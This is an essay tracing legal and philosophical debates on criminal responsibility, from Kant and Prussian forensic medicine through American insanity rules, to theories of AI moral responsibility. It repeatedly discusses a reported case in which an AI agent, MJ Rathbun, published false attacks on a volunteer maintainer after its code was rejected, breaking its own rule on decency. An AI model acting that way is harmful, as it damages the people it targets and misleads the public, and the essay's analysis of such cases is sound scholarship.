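Doctors entered Prussian courts early in the eighteenth century, when the jurist Christian Thomasius used their testimony against witch trials. They diagnosed insanity where theologians saw possession. But if doctors could trace one crime to the state of the body, perhaps they could trace every crime to it, and nobody would be accountable. Thomasius answered that people have a duty to look after their bodies, so a man who drank himself into insanity could at least be held responsible for drinking.

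Failla (2021), in *Madness and Kant's Philosophy*, draws attention to a note in which Kant criticises a judge for finding a woman insane. She had killed a child after being sentenced to the penitentiary, and the judge reasoned that anyone who draws correct conclusions from false premises is mad. Kant objected that this would make it easy to declare all criminals insane, people whom we should pity and cure but not punish. He had a point, since most crimes involve some false belief, such as the belief that the crime will go undetected.

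The jurist Ernst Ferdinand Klein, who helped write the new Prussian law code, had taken a more lenient view of a related case. A young prisoner had set fire to her penitentiary and insisted on being executed for it. Doctors found nothing wrong with her body or mind, but Klein argued that the law should spare people whose crimes arise from such mistaken ideas. Even if he and Kant had accepted the same medical report, they would have disagreed about what the law should do with her.

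Kant called madness a psychological question and expected people to answer it by observing conduct. He told his students in the 1780s that we experiment on one another, as when we test a servant's honesty. In the same lectures, as Ferrara notes in *Kant on mental illness, emotions and moral responsibility*, he distinguished attributing an action from imputing it. We can attribute an action to a madman or a drunkard, meaning that he did it, without imputing it to him as a free act. To apply this distinction, a court has to find out what state the accused was in.

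Kant refused to infer responsibility from the state of the body. A physician who finds a lesion in a murderer's brain may have found a cause of the murder, but Kant thought that the acts of sane people have natural causes too. The lesion excuses the murderer only if it took away her understanding or judgment, and the evidence for that is mostly what she said and did. Metzger's own evidence about mothers who killed their newborns was of this kind, since he relied on their confessions.

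But Kant added that physicians were "still not advanced enough" to explain or foresee such crimes from the machinery of the human body, which suggests that better physiology might one day give physicians a role in court. If so, it would only be a supporting role, because doctors must observe that people in a given brain state judge badly before they can treat that state as a sign of lost judgment. Researchers who study the internal states of a language model likewise have to check them against its behaviour.

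Metzger replied in 1800 by publishing a German translation of an older tract by Zacharias Platner, a physician who argued that insanity is rooted in the body, and that the body sustains even those cases that begin in the mind. In his comments, Metzger said he would gladly leave the matter to philosophers if they had the tools to see into the human soul, but for now he thought doctors were the better empirical psychologists. He later cited a Prussian decree that brought in two physicians whenever a criminal's state of mind was in doubt. Kant died in 1804 without answering. Metzger then anonymously published a biography of Kant that accused him of starting a feud with forensic medicine and called the feud insignificant.

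Metzger was probably right about who makes the better witness. A doctor who has treated many deluded patients is likely to recognise delusion more reliably than a professor who lectures on it. But Platner's argument about the body does not answer Kant's objection. If both sane and mad acts have bodily causes, finding such a cause cannot show which acts to excuse. Few people pressed the point. The philosopher Hoffbauer sided with Metzger in 1808, and in 1825 the physician Samuel Gottlieb von Vogel proposed leaving transcendental freedom to the transcendental philosophers, who had nothing to contribute to medicine's practical ends.

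### Howitz and the spoonful of blood

The best criticism of Kant from a physician came from the Dane Frantz Gotthard Howitz, who asked in *On madness and ascribing responsibility* (1824) how freedom could be independent of nature if wine could suspend it. On Kant's account, a drunkard loses his freedom when alcohol reaches his stomach and regains it when he has slept. King Charles VI of France was said to have gone mad after too long in the August sun. Doctors of Howitz's day treated delirium with leeches, which on Kant's view apparently meant that removing blood could restore a power outside the natural order.

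A Kantian can answer the case of drunkenness much as they would answer those of infancy and madness. Wine can stop a man from weighing principles without affecting whatever lies behind appearances.

Howitz's second objection is harder to answer. He read Kant as holding that freedom is either wholly present or wholly absent, since the senses can tempt a free person but never compel her. But the capacities freedom seems to depend on come in degrees. Howitz could find no sharp line between a child too young to punish and one old enough, or between hot temper and fury. If a spoonful of extra blood in the brain can abolish freedom in a fever, he asked, why can't the blood that rushes to the head in anger or shame reduce it?

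Ferrara explains that Kant separated affects, sudden feelings that overwhelm reflection, from passions, settled desires that leave a person able to reflect and form principles. On her reading, someone who kills in a burst of anger is morally closer to a sleepwalker than to a villain, while someone who nurses a desire for revenge has chosen it and is evil. The distinction depends on whether the person could reflect, so the amount of blood in the killer's head is irrelevant. But Kant's two categories provide no way to judge someone whose ability to reflect was only partly impaired.

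Howitz accepted that the law may have to draw arbitrary lines, but he thought philosophers should not mistake them for real boundaries. He also held that the power of reason rises and falls with the angle of the face and the height of the forehead, and he ranked Aboriginal Australians barely above animals. These claims were badly wrong, and they show the danger of confidently inferring moral capacity from the body.

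### From M'Naghten to Durham

English judges stated a criterion for the insanity defence in 1843. Daniel M'Naghten, who believed the governing party was persecuting him, had fatally shot the prime minister's private secretary, apparently mistaking him for the prime minister. A jury acquitted him, and after a public outcry the House of Lords asked the judges to state the law. They answered that an accused has a defence if disease of the mind gave him such a defect of reason that he did not know the nature and quality of his act, or did not know that it was wrong. Under this rule a disease excuses the accused only if it destroyed a particular kind of understanding, a requirement close to Kant's.

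Many American courts adopted the M'Naghten rule, and some added a defence for people who acted on an irresistible impulse. Judge Leventhal recalled in *United States v. Archie W. Brawner* (1972) that psychiatrists disliked the rule because they felt it forced them to answer questions about right and wrong, which were outside their expertise, and was too narrow to let them tell juries everything relevant. Scholars later argued that the psychiatrists had misunderstood the rule, because courts had almost always admitted any evidence of strange behaviour.

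The federal appeals court for Washington, D.C. tried to help them in *Durham v. United States* (1954), a case about a man whose diagnosis had changed repeatedly. According to the court's opinion, psychiatrists at St Elizabeths Hospital in Washington first diagnosed Monte Durham with "psychosis with psychopathic personality" and discharged him as recovered in 1949. After he broke his parole and passed several bad cheques, a jury found him to be of unsound mind and he returned to the hospital, where the diagnosis this time was "without mental disorder, psychopathic personality". The court ruled that an accused is not criminally responsible if his unlawful act was the product of a mental disease or defect. It explained that a disease can get better or worse and a defect cannot, but did not otherwise define either term.

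The M'Naghten rule specified the kind of understanding a defendant had to lack to be excused. Under Durham, jurors had to decide only whether the accused had a disease and whether it had produced the crime, and both sound like questions for a doctor. In 1956 the same court held that if all the psychiatrists agreed on both points in the defendant's favour, the judge had to take the issue away from the jury, which gave doctors the kind of authority Metzger had wanted for them.

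### A weekend at St Elizabeths

On a Friday afternoon in 1957, a psychiatrist from St Elizabeths told a court in Washington that a man with a sociopathic personality did not have a mental disease. By Monday morning the hospital's staff had reclassified the condition as a mental disease, without any new findings from patients. Because the law excused people for acts that a "mental disease" had produced, the staff had also changed who could be excused.

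Comer Blocker, accused of shooting Frances Hall dead in April 1957, was the first to benefit. Three psychiatrists had testified at his trial that he had no mental disease, and the jury convicted him. After the reclassification, he argued that he was a sociopath and was entitled to a trial at which psychiatrists could call his condition a disease. The appeals court agreed. A second jury also convicted him, and he again received a death sentence. Judge Edgerton (1961), in *Comer Blocker, Appellant, v. United States of America, Appellee*, reversed that conviction as well, because the trial judge had given the jury contradictory instructions about the burden of proof.

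Warren Burger, later Chief Justice of the United States, agreed with the result but wanted to abandon the rule. In his separate opinion he admitted he had been wrong to vote for Blocker's second trial, since the court had let a hospital alter the scope of the law by changing its own vocabulary. He accepted that the law should follow real discoveries in medicine, but he could find no scientific basis for this change. Psychiatrists could not agree on what a mental disease was, and he quoted one who denied that it existed. More fundamentally, Burger objected to the rule even when the diagnosis was right. He thought a disease that had produced a crime should excuse the defendant only if it had left him substantially unable to appreciate what he was doing or to control it.

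Burger also recognised that no expert could supply the standard. He wrote that the law has to proceed on the "scientifically unprovable assumption" that human beings make choices, and that a standard of criminal responsibility expresses a society's morality. Psychiatrists should describe a defendant's mind as fully as they can, in their own terms, and the jury should then decide whether a person in that condition is to blame. Kant would have recognised this division of labour, but he would have called a philosopher as the expert instead of a physician.

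The new label did not even make trials easier. In *United States v. Amburgey* (D.D.C. 1960), two St Elizabeths psychiatrists testified for the defence that a sociopathic personality was now a mental disease, but they could give no opinion on whether the disease had produced the crimes.

A rule for AI systems could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a law exempted any system whose developer classified its behaviour as a malfunction. The developer could then decide, by editing a technical manual, whether MJ Rathbun was to blame for its attack on Shambaugh. The problem would remain even if the developer were honest, because people can classify malfunctions for engineering purposes without asking what deserves blame.

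### Brawner and the limits on experts

The court spent the 1960s fixing problems with its rule. In 1962 it legally defined "mental disease" as an abnormal condition that substantially affects mental or emotional processes and substantially impairs control of behaviour. After that, a hospital's label for a condition no longer decided a case. In 1967 the court barred experts from testifying about whether a crime was the "product" of a disease.

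Archie Brawner's trial shows why that question caused so much trouble. After a day of drinking wine, Brawner hurt his jaw in a fight at a party. He left, saying that he was going to get his boys and that "someone is going to die tonight", and came back with a gun. He fired five shots through a closed metal door and killed Billy Ford. All the experts agreed that Brawner had a mental abnormality associated with epilepsy, which drink and a blow to the head would make worse. Defence witnesses thought this abnormality had caused the shooting. A government psychiatrist thought the shooting did not look like the result of a seizure or a psychiatric disorder, and said of Brawner, "He was just mad", meaning angry.

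In 1972 the court gave up the Durham rule and adopted a test from the American Law Institute, an association of lawyers and judges that drafts model laws. Under this test, a person is not responsible if mental disease or defect left him without substantial capacity either to appreciate that his conduct was wrong or to conform it to the law. The word "substantial" partly allows for the degrees that Howitz had described. The court also considered asking jurors whether the defendant's capacity was so impaired that he could not justly be held responsible. It rejected this direct moral question because it feared that an instruction about justice would leave jurors without limits.

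The federal appeals court in Philadelphia had adopted a different test in 1961, under which only control mattered. A defendant who could not tell right from wrong had no defence if he could still control himself. In 1982 a Washington jury acquitted John Hinckley, who had shot President Reagan, by reason of insanity. Two years later, Congress removed loss of control as grounds for the federal insanity defence and limited it to defendants whose severe mental disease left them unable to appreciate what they were doing or that it was wrong.

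The American Psychiatric Association had conceded that its members could not reliably distinguish an irresistible impulse from one that a person merely failed to resist, but psychiatrists had not discovered that everyone can control themselves. The concession is a good reason to distrust testimony about loss of control, but not to think that someone who really could not control himself deserves punishment.

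The same Act of Congress added Rule 704(b) to the Federal Rules of Evidence. The rule bars experts in criminal cases from giving an opinion on whether the defendant had a mental state or condition that is an element of the crime or of a defence. A psychiatrist may tell the jury that the defendant had schizophrenia and believed his victim was a demon, but not that he was therefore unable to appreciate that the killing was wrong. Jurors can often guess what the psychiatrist would have said, so the rule probably changes fewer verdicts than its supporters hoped. But it does stop experts from presenting a conclusion about responsibility as a medical finding.

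### Adolescents and the death penalty

Courts have sometimes given science a larger role. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that states may not execute anyone for a crime committed before the age of eighteen. Christopher Simmons was seventeen when he and a younger friend broke into Shirley Crook's home, tied her up and threw her from a bridge. No version of the M'Naghten rule would have helped him, because he had planned the murder and assured his friends that they would escape punishment as minors.

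Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion named three differences between adolescents and adults. Adolescents are more impulsive and less mature. They are more vulnerable to pressure, especially from friends, and have less power to leave a bad environment. Their characters are also still forming, so even a terrible crime is weaker evidence of a depraved character. Kennedy supported these claims with developmental psychology research on how adolescents behave and with what any parent knows. Medical organisations had also submitted brain-imaging evidence, but he did not rely on it.

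This evidence bore on culpability because the Court had already held that the death penalty is only for the worst offenders. Given that premise, facts about self-control and peer pressure could show that adolescents are seldom among them. Someone who thought that any deliberate murderer deserves death could accept the same research and find it irrelevant.

Research did not fix the age at eighteen either. Kennedy conceded that the differences do not disappear at eighteen and that some younger people are already mature, but he held that the law had to draw a line somewhere. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, pointed out that the American Psychological Association had argued in an earlier case that adolescents are mature enough to decide about abortion without their parents. A fair reply is that making a medical decision over several days is different from resisting one's friends at night.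 The exchange shows that "maturity" is not a single quantity that psychologists can measure for a court, so somebody has to decide which kind of maturity matters for which purpose.

### Telling judges about a psychopath's brain

Psychopathy is a harder case. Someone who feels no fear or remorse is likely to offend again, but there may also be reason to excuse him, because he may lack what holds other people back. To test how judges deal with this, Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery (2012), in *The Double-Edged Sword*, asked 181 state trial judges from nineteen US states to sentence a fictional offender based on a real one. He had beaten a restaurant manager with a gun and left him with permanent brain damage. All the judges read a psychiatrist's testimony that the man was a psychopath. About half also read a neurobiologist's account of the probable causes, which included a gene variant and abnormal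 brain development. The researchers also varied whether the prosecution or the defence presented this account.

Judges who read only the diagnosis gave an average sentence of 13.93 years, while those who also read the biological explanation gave 12.83 years, about eight per cent less. The share of judges who mentioned any mitigating factor rose from 29.7% to 47.8%. Most judges in both groups still listed aggravating factors, and both averages were well above the roughly nine years that the judges considered typical for aggravated battery.

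So a biological explanation can reduce punishment, though in this case not by much. It is less clear whether it should. If the judges reasoned that the man's brain had made him do it, they made the mistake Kant warned against, since presumably something in the brain also leads an ordinary robber to rob. They would have had a better reason if the neurobiologist's account persuaded them that the man was less able to restrain himself, and not merely callous. The two groups read different testimony, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations. It also cannot show which sentence was just, because a psychopath's inability to care about his victims excuses him under some criteria of responsibility and not under others.

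### Greene and Cohen against Morse

So far, courts and legislators have chosen the criteria and scientists have provided evidence about who meets them. In *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything* (2004), the psychologist Joshua Greene and the neuroscientist Jonathan Cohen say they think science will eventually change the criteria too. They accept that neuroscience doesn't threaten the law as written, under which responsibility depends on whether a defendant was generally capable of rational behaviour. People can be rational even if physical causes determine everything they do. But Greene and Cohen think most people support punishment because they picture the mind as something separate from the brain, which could have chosen otherwise whatever the brain was doing, and think wrongdoers deserve to suffer for that choice. They expect people to give up this picture as neuroscientists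 trace decisions in finer detail. People would still want to lock up dangerous criminals and deter others, but would stop thinking that anyone deserves to suffer.

Greene and Cohen's main example is a man they call Mr Puppet. A group of scientists has chosen his genes and arranged his upbringing so that he will very probably become a violent criminal, and he commits a murder. Mr Puppet is as rational as other murderers and acts on his own desires, yet Greene and Cohen think most people would hesitate to blame him once the scientists had explained what they did. Greene and Cohen ask how he differs from any other criminal. Nobody chooses their own genes or childhood, and it is hard to see why it should matter that somebody planned Mr Puppet's.

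The legal scholar Stephen Morse replies that being caused to act is not an excuse, and he calls the contrary belief the "fundamental psycholegal error". If it were an excuse, it would excuse everyone, and the law would have no reason to treat a deluded man differently from a contract killer. The law excuses people because they could not reason properly or because someone coerced them, and a cause matters only if it had one of those effects. In *Brain Overclaim Syndrome and Criminal Responsibility* (2006), Morse applied this to *Roper*. He argued that adolescents are less culpable because they behave less maturely, and that scans of their brains add little to what we learn by watching them. He admits that neuroscience could overturn responsibility altogether if it showed that people's reasons and intentions never affect what they do, because then nobody would be an agent in the sense that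 the law requires. He thinks no experiment has come close to showing this.

Morse has the stronger logical argument. Even if Greene and Cohen are right about how people will react, a change in people's intuitions is not evidence that the old criteria were mistaken. To reach that conclusion, they need the normative premise that nobody deserves to suffer for an act unless they were free in a sense that rules out determination by natural causes. Kant would have been sympathetic to this premise. He had observed in 1783 that a fatalist must regard all retributive punishment as unjust, and he dismissed freedom that is compatible with such determination as the freedom of a turnspit. Unlike Greene and Cohen, he thought no scientist could ever show that people lack the stronger kind. Morse rejects the premise, and mapping the brain in more detail will not show whether he is right.

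AI systems provide a rough test of the prediction, if not of the argument. People already know that an AI system is a mechanism, so if seeing the mechanism dissolved blame, they should hardly blame AI systems. But in the experiments by Lima and colleagues, participants blamed AI systems about as much as they blamed humans for the same bail decisions. Greene and Cohen could reasonably reply that these participants read short descriptions and never saw the mechanism at work. Morse's view is easier to apply. For him, responsibility depends on whether MJ Rathbun could recognise reasons against publishing the attack and let them guide what it did, even if its output had causes that engineers could in principle trace in full.

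## The view that responsibility depends on capacities that can be tested

An engineer could try to answer Morse's question about MJ Rathbun by restoring the agent's files, giving it a better reason not to publish the attack, and seeing what it does. Many philosophers think that judgments of responsibility depend on the answers to questions like this. On this view, moral philosophy identifies the capacities a being needs to be responsible, and whether a particular person, animal or machine has them is a matter of fact.

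The best argument for this view extends Morse's point about excuses from people to machines. Judges excuse a sleepwalker and convict a poisoner because the poisoner knew what she was doing and could have responded to a reason to stop, while the sleepwalker could not. Witnesses can describe such differences, and judges can use them to decide most human cases without assuming a freedom outside nature. If these capacities are what make people responsible, it would be arbitrary to ignore them in a machine that had them.

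In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) imagines an extraterrestrial called TJ, who lands on Earth and talks with people in English, but whose inner workings nobody yet understands. People's intuitions about TJ would probably conflict. Semler proposes to settle the criteria for moral agency first and then find ways to test TJ for them. On her approach, even if we later discovered that TJ's brain was made of gummy worms, the material alone could not disqualify TJ, because different materials can support the same capacity.

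Semler accepts only criteria that someone could in principle test. Kant thought that freedom, the decisive condition, could not be tested. Semler concedes that if he or anyone else is right that the decisive condition is untestable, her method will miss it, but she adds that every other method will too. This is a good reason to use her method when we need to judge a new kind of being, but it does not show that every condition for responsibility is testable.

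### Receptivity, reactivity and ownership

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the best-known list of criteria in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They began with cases like Frankfurt's, in which Jones seems responsible although he has no real alternative, because Black stands ready to force him. Fischer and Ravizza looked at the process that actually produced Jones's action, which they called the mechanism, rather than at what else he could have done. Black never intervened, so the mechanism was Jones's deliberation. They held that Jones is responsible if this mechanism was moderately responsive to reasons and was his own.

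To find out whether a mechanism is responsive to reasons, we hold it fixed and imagine different reasons. Receptivity is the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity is the capacity to act on them. Fischer and Ravizza demanded more of receptivity, requiring the agent to recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that other people can understand and that fits the facts. A driver who saw a $1,000 fine as a good reason not to park on the pavement, but not a $2,000 fine, would fail this requirement. Reactivity requires only one possible situation in which the same mechanism would have led the agent to do otherwise for a good reason.

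Fischer and Ravizza set this second standard low so that weak-willed people would not escape blame. Someone who sees why he should repay a loan but keeps the money anyway is still responsible. They argued that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. The philosopher Alfred Mele disagreed, imagining a man so afraid of the outdoors that only a fire would get him out of his house. The man can react to one reason, but it seems harsh to blame him for missing a wedding.

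Language models may have more trouble with receptivity. A person who understands a reason usually still understands it in different words. If MJ Rathbun would have dropped the attack when told politely that its claims were false, but not when told bluntly, its pattern of recognition would look more like the driver's than an ordinary adult's.

It is also unclear what the test should hold fixed. If the mechanism is the language model alone, the soul file is part of the circumstances, and we can vary it to see how the model responds. If the mechanism includes the soul file, the instruction not to stand down has to stay in place throughout the test. The agent might seem responsive on the first description but not on the second. Fischer and Ravizza relied on common sense to tell one mechanism from another. This works reasonably well for people, but common sense is little help with an agent whose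 operator keeps switching its model.

Fischer and Ravizza's other condition is ownership. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) summarises it as a requirement that agents understand and accept the mechanisms behind their moral decisions. In the original theory, people do this by taking responsibility, usually as they grow up. They come to see that their choices affect the world, and they accept that others may fairly praise or resent them for what they do. They must also hold these beliefs because of the evidence, and not, for instance, because someone implanted them. MJ Rathbun accepted blame in one post and later described itself as bound by its parameters, which suggests that it had no settled view of itself to own. A developer could train a model to be more consistent, but then somebody would have implanted the belief. (Critics who think that manufacture rules out responsibility make much of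 this.)

The same theory can also be used to keep responsibility with people. According to *Human-controllable AI*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapted it into two conditions for meaningful human control of a machine. The system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons, and its conduct must be traceable to a responsible human being. A machine that met the first condition would also partly meet Fischer and Ravizza's test for being responsible itself. So evidence that a system responds to moral reasons could support blaming the system, its operator, or both.

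### List and Pettit's three conditions

Christian List and Philip Pettit were thinking mainly of companies and other organisations when they wrote *Group Agency* (2011), but they stated their criteria generally enough to cover machines. An agent, on their account, has states that represent how things are and states that specify how things should be, and it acts to bring the first into line with the second. They gave a simple robot as an example. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, quotes their three further conditions, which they considered necessary and sufficient for holding an agent responsible:

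Normative significance: the agent faces a choice in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.

Judgmental capacity: it has the understanding and the access to evidence that it needs to judge its options in those terms.

Relevant control: it has the control required to choose between the options.

MJ Rathbun clearly met the first condition, since publishing false claims about a volunteer was a significant choice. It is more doubtful that the agent met the second. It had Shambaugh's explanation, and its apology shows that it could produce the right moral vocabulary, but understanding requires more than that.

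Dai thinks that AI systems fall short mainly on control. A system that writes "action A is better than action B" has not done A by writing this, and may have no means of doing it. This was a reasonable point about the chatbots of early 2024, but it applies less to an agent with its own accounts. MJ Rathbun could choose whether to publish its essay, and the writing was itself the harmful act. Dai adds that even where a model controls its text, it could be responsible only for particular outputs and not for wider patterns of harm. That would not rule out blaming MJ Rathbun for one essay. She also objects that there may be no penalty anyone could usefully impose on a model, but this concerns only how people could hold it responsible.

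### Choice at the level of the agent

List has since worked out what control would mean for a machine. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that anything has free will if and only if it meets these conditions:

Intentional agency: it can pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.

Alternative possibilities: there are different courses of action it could take.

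Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of what it does.

A mental state is a difference-making cause of an action if the agent would not have performed the action without that state, and would still have performed it with that state in other, similar circumstances. List's example is raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. Without the intention to vote yes, he would not have raised his arm, and with it he would have raised his arm even if the meeting had gone slightly differently. The exact state of his neurons is too specific to pass this test, because he could have had the same intention and raised his arm even if a few of them had fired differently. The intention therefore explains the vote, although neurons carry it out.

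We could look for a similar cause of the attack on Shambaugh. Suppose engineers found a state in MJ Rathbun that worked as a goal of discrediting whoever rejected its code. If removing the goal stopped the attack, and restoring it led to similar attacks in slightly different disputes, the goal would be a difference-making cause. But if trivial changes to a web page's layout could start or stop the attacks, no goal of the agent's would have controlled them.

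One objection is that a computer running a deterministic algorithm has no alternatives. List replies that whether a system has alternatives depends on the level at which we describe it. Suppose an agent's beliefs and goals are in state M, and the hardware can realise M in two ways, m1 and m2. m1 always leads to a polite reply and m2 always leads to an angry one. Anyone who knows that the hardware is in m1 can rule out the angry reply. But a description in terms of beliefs and goals mentions only M, which is compatible with both replies. The system is therefore deterministic at the hardware level and indeterministic at the level of beliefs and goals. List thinks that free will requires alternatives only at the higher level, where we describe agents, and that it does not matter if there are none at the level of circuits or neurons.

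This can look like a trick, because a vague description always leaves more possibilities open. A tossed coin could also land either way if we leave out its exact spin, yet it doesn't choose how to land. List can reply that a coin has no beliefs or goals. In his view, the alternatives count only if the best explanation of the system's behavior describes it as an agent choosing between them. We need such explanations to understand people. Political scientists who want to know why someone voted for one party over another have to assume that she had a choice, and they cannot replace that assumption with a description of her neurons.

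Kant would not have been satisfied, because whatever put the hardware in m1 happened before the reply. The agent's freedom would still be that of a turnspit. List does not deny that the lower-level causes precede the reply, but he thinks that nobody controls the whole history of her own character and that judges never require it. His general approach is common. In a survey he cites, almost 60% of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists. He and Kant disagree about which kind of freedom we should care about, and they could agree about every circuit and neuron without resolving that disagreement.

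List sets a minimum standard so that not every gadget counts as having free will. We can describe a chess computer as choosing the move it considers best, but we can explain it equally well as following a rule that determines each board position from the last. He would attribute free will only where a system is clearly better explained as an agent making choices. He allows that this may be true of an AI system too complex for any other explanation to be practical. He treats a successful explanation as evidence of a real capacity, not as what makes the capacity exist. If better tools made another explanation practical, they wouldn't take away the system's free will, but they might show that engineers had been wrong to see a choice.

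List would not conclude that an AI system was morally responsible just because it met all three conditions. He calls free will a descriptive notion because attributing it to a system helps to explain what the system does, and implies nothing about how anyone should treat it. Great apes probably have free will in this sense. Moral responsibility is normative, and it requires both free will and moral agency, which includes the capacity to think in moral terms.

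The three conditions are also harder to apply than they look. List thinks there are good reasons to regard many AI systems as having beliefs and desires. Semler, who shares his general approach, concluded in the same year that existing systems have no mental states and so cannot act intentionally, though she thinks future ones might. Both think evidence bears on this question, but their disagreement about the first condition is awkward for their shared view that the conditions can be tested.

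### Beckers's definition and the two assassins

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) defines moral responsibility precisely enough to program. The definition uses causal models, which are sets of equations that show how each variable depends on others. We can use them to calculate what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

Suppose an agent does a, and outcome o follows. Let Pr(o | a) be the probability, in the agent's own view before acting, that o will happen if it does a. On Beckers's definition, the agent is responsible for o if it meets two conditions:

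Causal condition: doing a caused o.

The epistemic condition requires that the agent had an alternative b to its action a such that either the outcome o was more probable given a than given b, or the two probabilities were equal and the agent thought a more likely than b to be the cause of o.

In Beckers's account, roughly, an action causes an outcome if it belongs to a set of facts that guarantees the outcome, and the set would no longer guarantee it without the action. The action can cause the outcome through a chain of such steps. There must also be an alternative action that would not have caused the outcome by the same route.

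His first example is a pair of assassins who shoot a victim at the same moment, each bullet fatal. Let A1 and A2 be 1 if the first and second assassins shoot and 0 if they do not, and let V be 1 if the victim dies. The model is the single equation V = A1 or A2, and in this case all three variables are 1. The first assassin's shot guarantees the death whatever the second does, and without any shots, nothing in the model guarantees it. If the first assassin had held fire, that would not have caused the death, because the second shot was enough by itself. So the first assassin meets the causal condition, and by symmetry so does the second.

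Suppose the first assassin is 90% sure that the second will shoot. The probability of death is 1 if she shoots and 0.9 if she does not, so she is responsible because shooting raises the probability. If she is certain that the second will shoot, the probability is 1 either way. But shooting would certainly make her a cause of the death and holding fire would not, so she is still responsible under the second part of the epistemic condition. Beckers added this part because otherwise every member of a reliable firing squad could escape responsibility on the grounds that the others were certain to shoot.

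*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) uses a rival definition that gives a different answer. It follows a line of work in which an agent is responsible for an outcome only if it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome no matter what anyone else did. If the assassins decide simultaneously, neither has such a strategy, because if one held fire, the other could still shoot. Neither is therefore responsible, and neither would be even if only one of them had pulled the trigger. The paper treats such results as responsibility gaps and examines whether further levels of responsibility could close them. Most people will prefer Beckers's answer in this case because they are already confident that the assassins are to blame, not because they have learned anything new about them.

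Beckers also defines degrees of responsibility. An assassin's degree is the amount by which she thought shooting would raise the probability of death, plus α times the amount by which she thought it would raise the probability of her causing the death. Suppose the first assassin is reliable and the second usually loses his nerve. She thinks there is a 10% chance that he will shoot, and he thinks there is a 90% chance that she will. If both shoot, her degree of responsibility is 0.9 + α and his is 0.1 + α. She is nine times as responsible as he is if α is 0, but less than twice as responsible if α is 1. Beckers says that α expresses the relative importance of the two measures but does not say what its value should be.

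His definition also covers less than its title suggests. Beckers assumes that an AI system controls any action that results from the correct operation of its program, so he takes for granted the idea of control that Fischer and Ravizza spent a book trying to define. He treats responsibility as weaker than blame, which also requires us to consider how bad the outcome was, what else could have happened, and what the agent would have had to give up to act differently. MJ Rathbun could therefore meet his definition without being a proper target of blame.

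### Floridi and Sanders: moral agents without minds

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed much less demanding criteria in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They wanted to be able to say that a computer system had done something morally wrong without first solving the problem of other minds. They required an agent to be interactive, meaning that it affects its environment and responds to it; autonomous, meaning that it can change its own state without an outside prompt; and adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which it does so. They counted such an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm. Whether something has the three features depends on the level of detail at which we describe it.

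Floridi and Sanders separated being a moral agent from being responsible, and they did not require free will or mental states for moral agency. They compared artificial agents to search-and-rescue dogs, which are praised for the good they do, although for the dogs it is a game. They thought people could likewise identify a program as the source of a wrong and modify, disconnect or delete it without blaming it.

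By these criteria MJ Rathbun was very probably a moral agent. It responded to its environment, worked for 59 hours without a break, and could rewrite its own instructions. But this supports only the conclusion that the agent was a source of harm and that somebody should have shut it down, which few people would dispute. Semler calls their view revisionist because it changes what "moral agent" means so that machines can qualify. The new definition is legitimate and may help engineers decide which programs to monitor, but it leaves open whether a machine can be blamed, which is what most people want to know when they ask whether it is a moral agent.

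### Measuring a commitment

In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) wants criteria that are demanding enough for blame but that researchers can still test. He argues that an AI system is accountable if it is committed strongly enough to the relevant norms, such as traffic laws for a self-driving car. People sometimes break norms they are committed to, so a commitment is more than a habit of compliance. He doubts that researchers will soon be able to read a system's beliefs and desires from its internal states, so he proposes to measure a commitment by making the norm harder to follow and recording when the system stops following it.

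The experimenter chooses a goal, such as avoiding animal products, and identifies the constraints on how well the system can pursue it. A constraint can be any material fact about the system, such as hunger in a person or misleading text in a language model's input. The experimenter then adds or removes constraints. If the system adjusts its approach so that it still does as well as anything could under the new constraints, it has what Fleig-Goldstein calls a meta-reflective capacity towards the goal. He claims this capacity is necessary and sufficient for a commitment. The constraints under which the system fails show how strong the commitment is.

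He illustrates this with vegans. One will eat meat if she is very hungry and there is nothing else, another only if she is starving on a desert island, and a third would rather die. One commitment is stronger than another if every constraint that defeats it also defeats the other, and at least one constraint defeats only the other. Often this measure does not rank two commitments, as when one vegan gives in only to hunger and another only to social embarrassment.

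Fleig-Goldstein finds limited commitments in language models. GPT-3 would often agree when a user insisted that 3 + 3 = 7, but its successor GPT-4 stuck to the right answer. He takes this as evidence that GPT-4 had some commitment to norms of reasoning. The norm in this example is very easy to follow, and the example mainly shows how the method works.

A plausible first reading of the Matplotlib case under this method is that any commitment MJ Rathbun had to decent behaviour was weak, because the agent broke its soul file's rule against being an asshole after one routine rejection. But perhaps it was committed to a different rule, one that requires decency only until someone stands in its way. Fleig-Goldstein distinguishes these possibilities by asking what would happen if someone strengthened a vegan's resolve. She should hold out longer if she thinks it wrong to eat meat on the island but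 lacks the resolve to refuse, whereas her behaviour won't change if her rule allows meat in emergencies. Engineers could run a similar test by giving MJ Rathbun more time to review its draft, or reminding it of the rule, and seeing whether it still published.

We cannot tell from these measurements which failures deserve blame. Fleig-Goldstein divides constraints into excusable, forgivable and competence-undermining. A driver who misses a speed-limit sign because another car is overtaking dangerously has an excuse. One who misses it because he is upset about work deserves a ticket but can keep his licence. One who keeps driving drunk should lose his licence. The main test is whether the agent could reasonably have overcome the constraint. Fleig-Goldstein admits that the lines are hard to draw and may reflect social convention.

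Under his scheme, someone who cannot improve at all counts as incompetent, so others may lock that person up for safety but should not blame them. Kant, by contrast, considered the born villain all the more guilty. The two could agree on every measurement of the villain's commitments and still disagree about whether he deserves punishment.

### Who chooses the list

Semler recognises that whether an AI system counts as a moral agent could depend simply on which definition we adopt. She finds at least eight things that philosophers have meant by the term, including having moral obligations, deserving praise and blame, and acting competently in moral matters. She proposes working out the criteria before considering whether any machine meets them, which should stop people from choosing criteria to suit a conclusion they already want.

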